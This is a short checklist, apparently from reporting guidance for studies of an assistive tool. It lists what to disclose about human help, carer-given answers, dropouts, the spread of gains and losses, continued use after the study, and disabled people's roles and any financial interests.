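- **Human help:** who gave it, what they did and how many minutes it took.
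- **Answers:** which came from users and which from carers.
- **Missing people:** how many left, at what point and why, with a range showing how much their results could change the conclusion.
- **Spread:** how many people gained, how many lost and by how much.
- **Later use:** how many people still used the tool after the researchers had gone, and why the others stopped.
- **Roles:** what disabled people decided about the study, whether the researchers paid them, and who had a financial interest in the tool.
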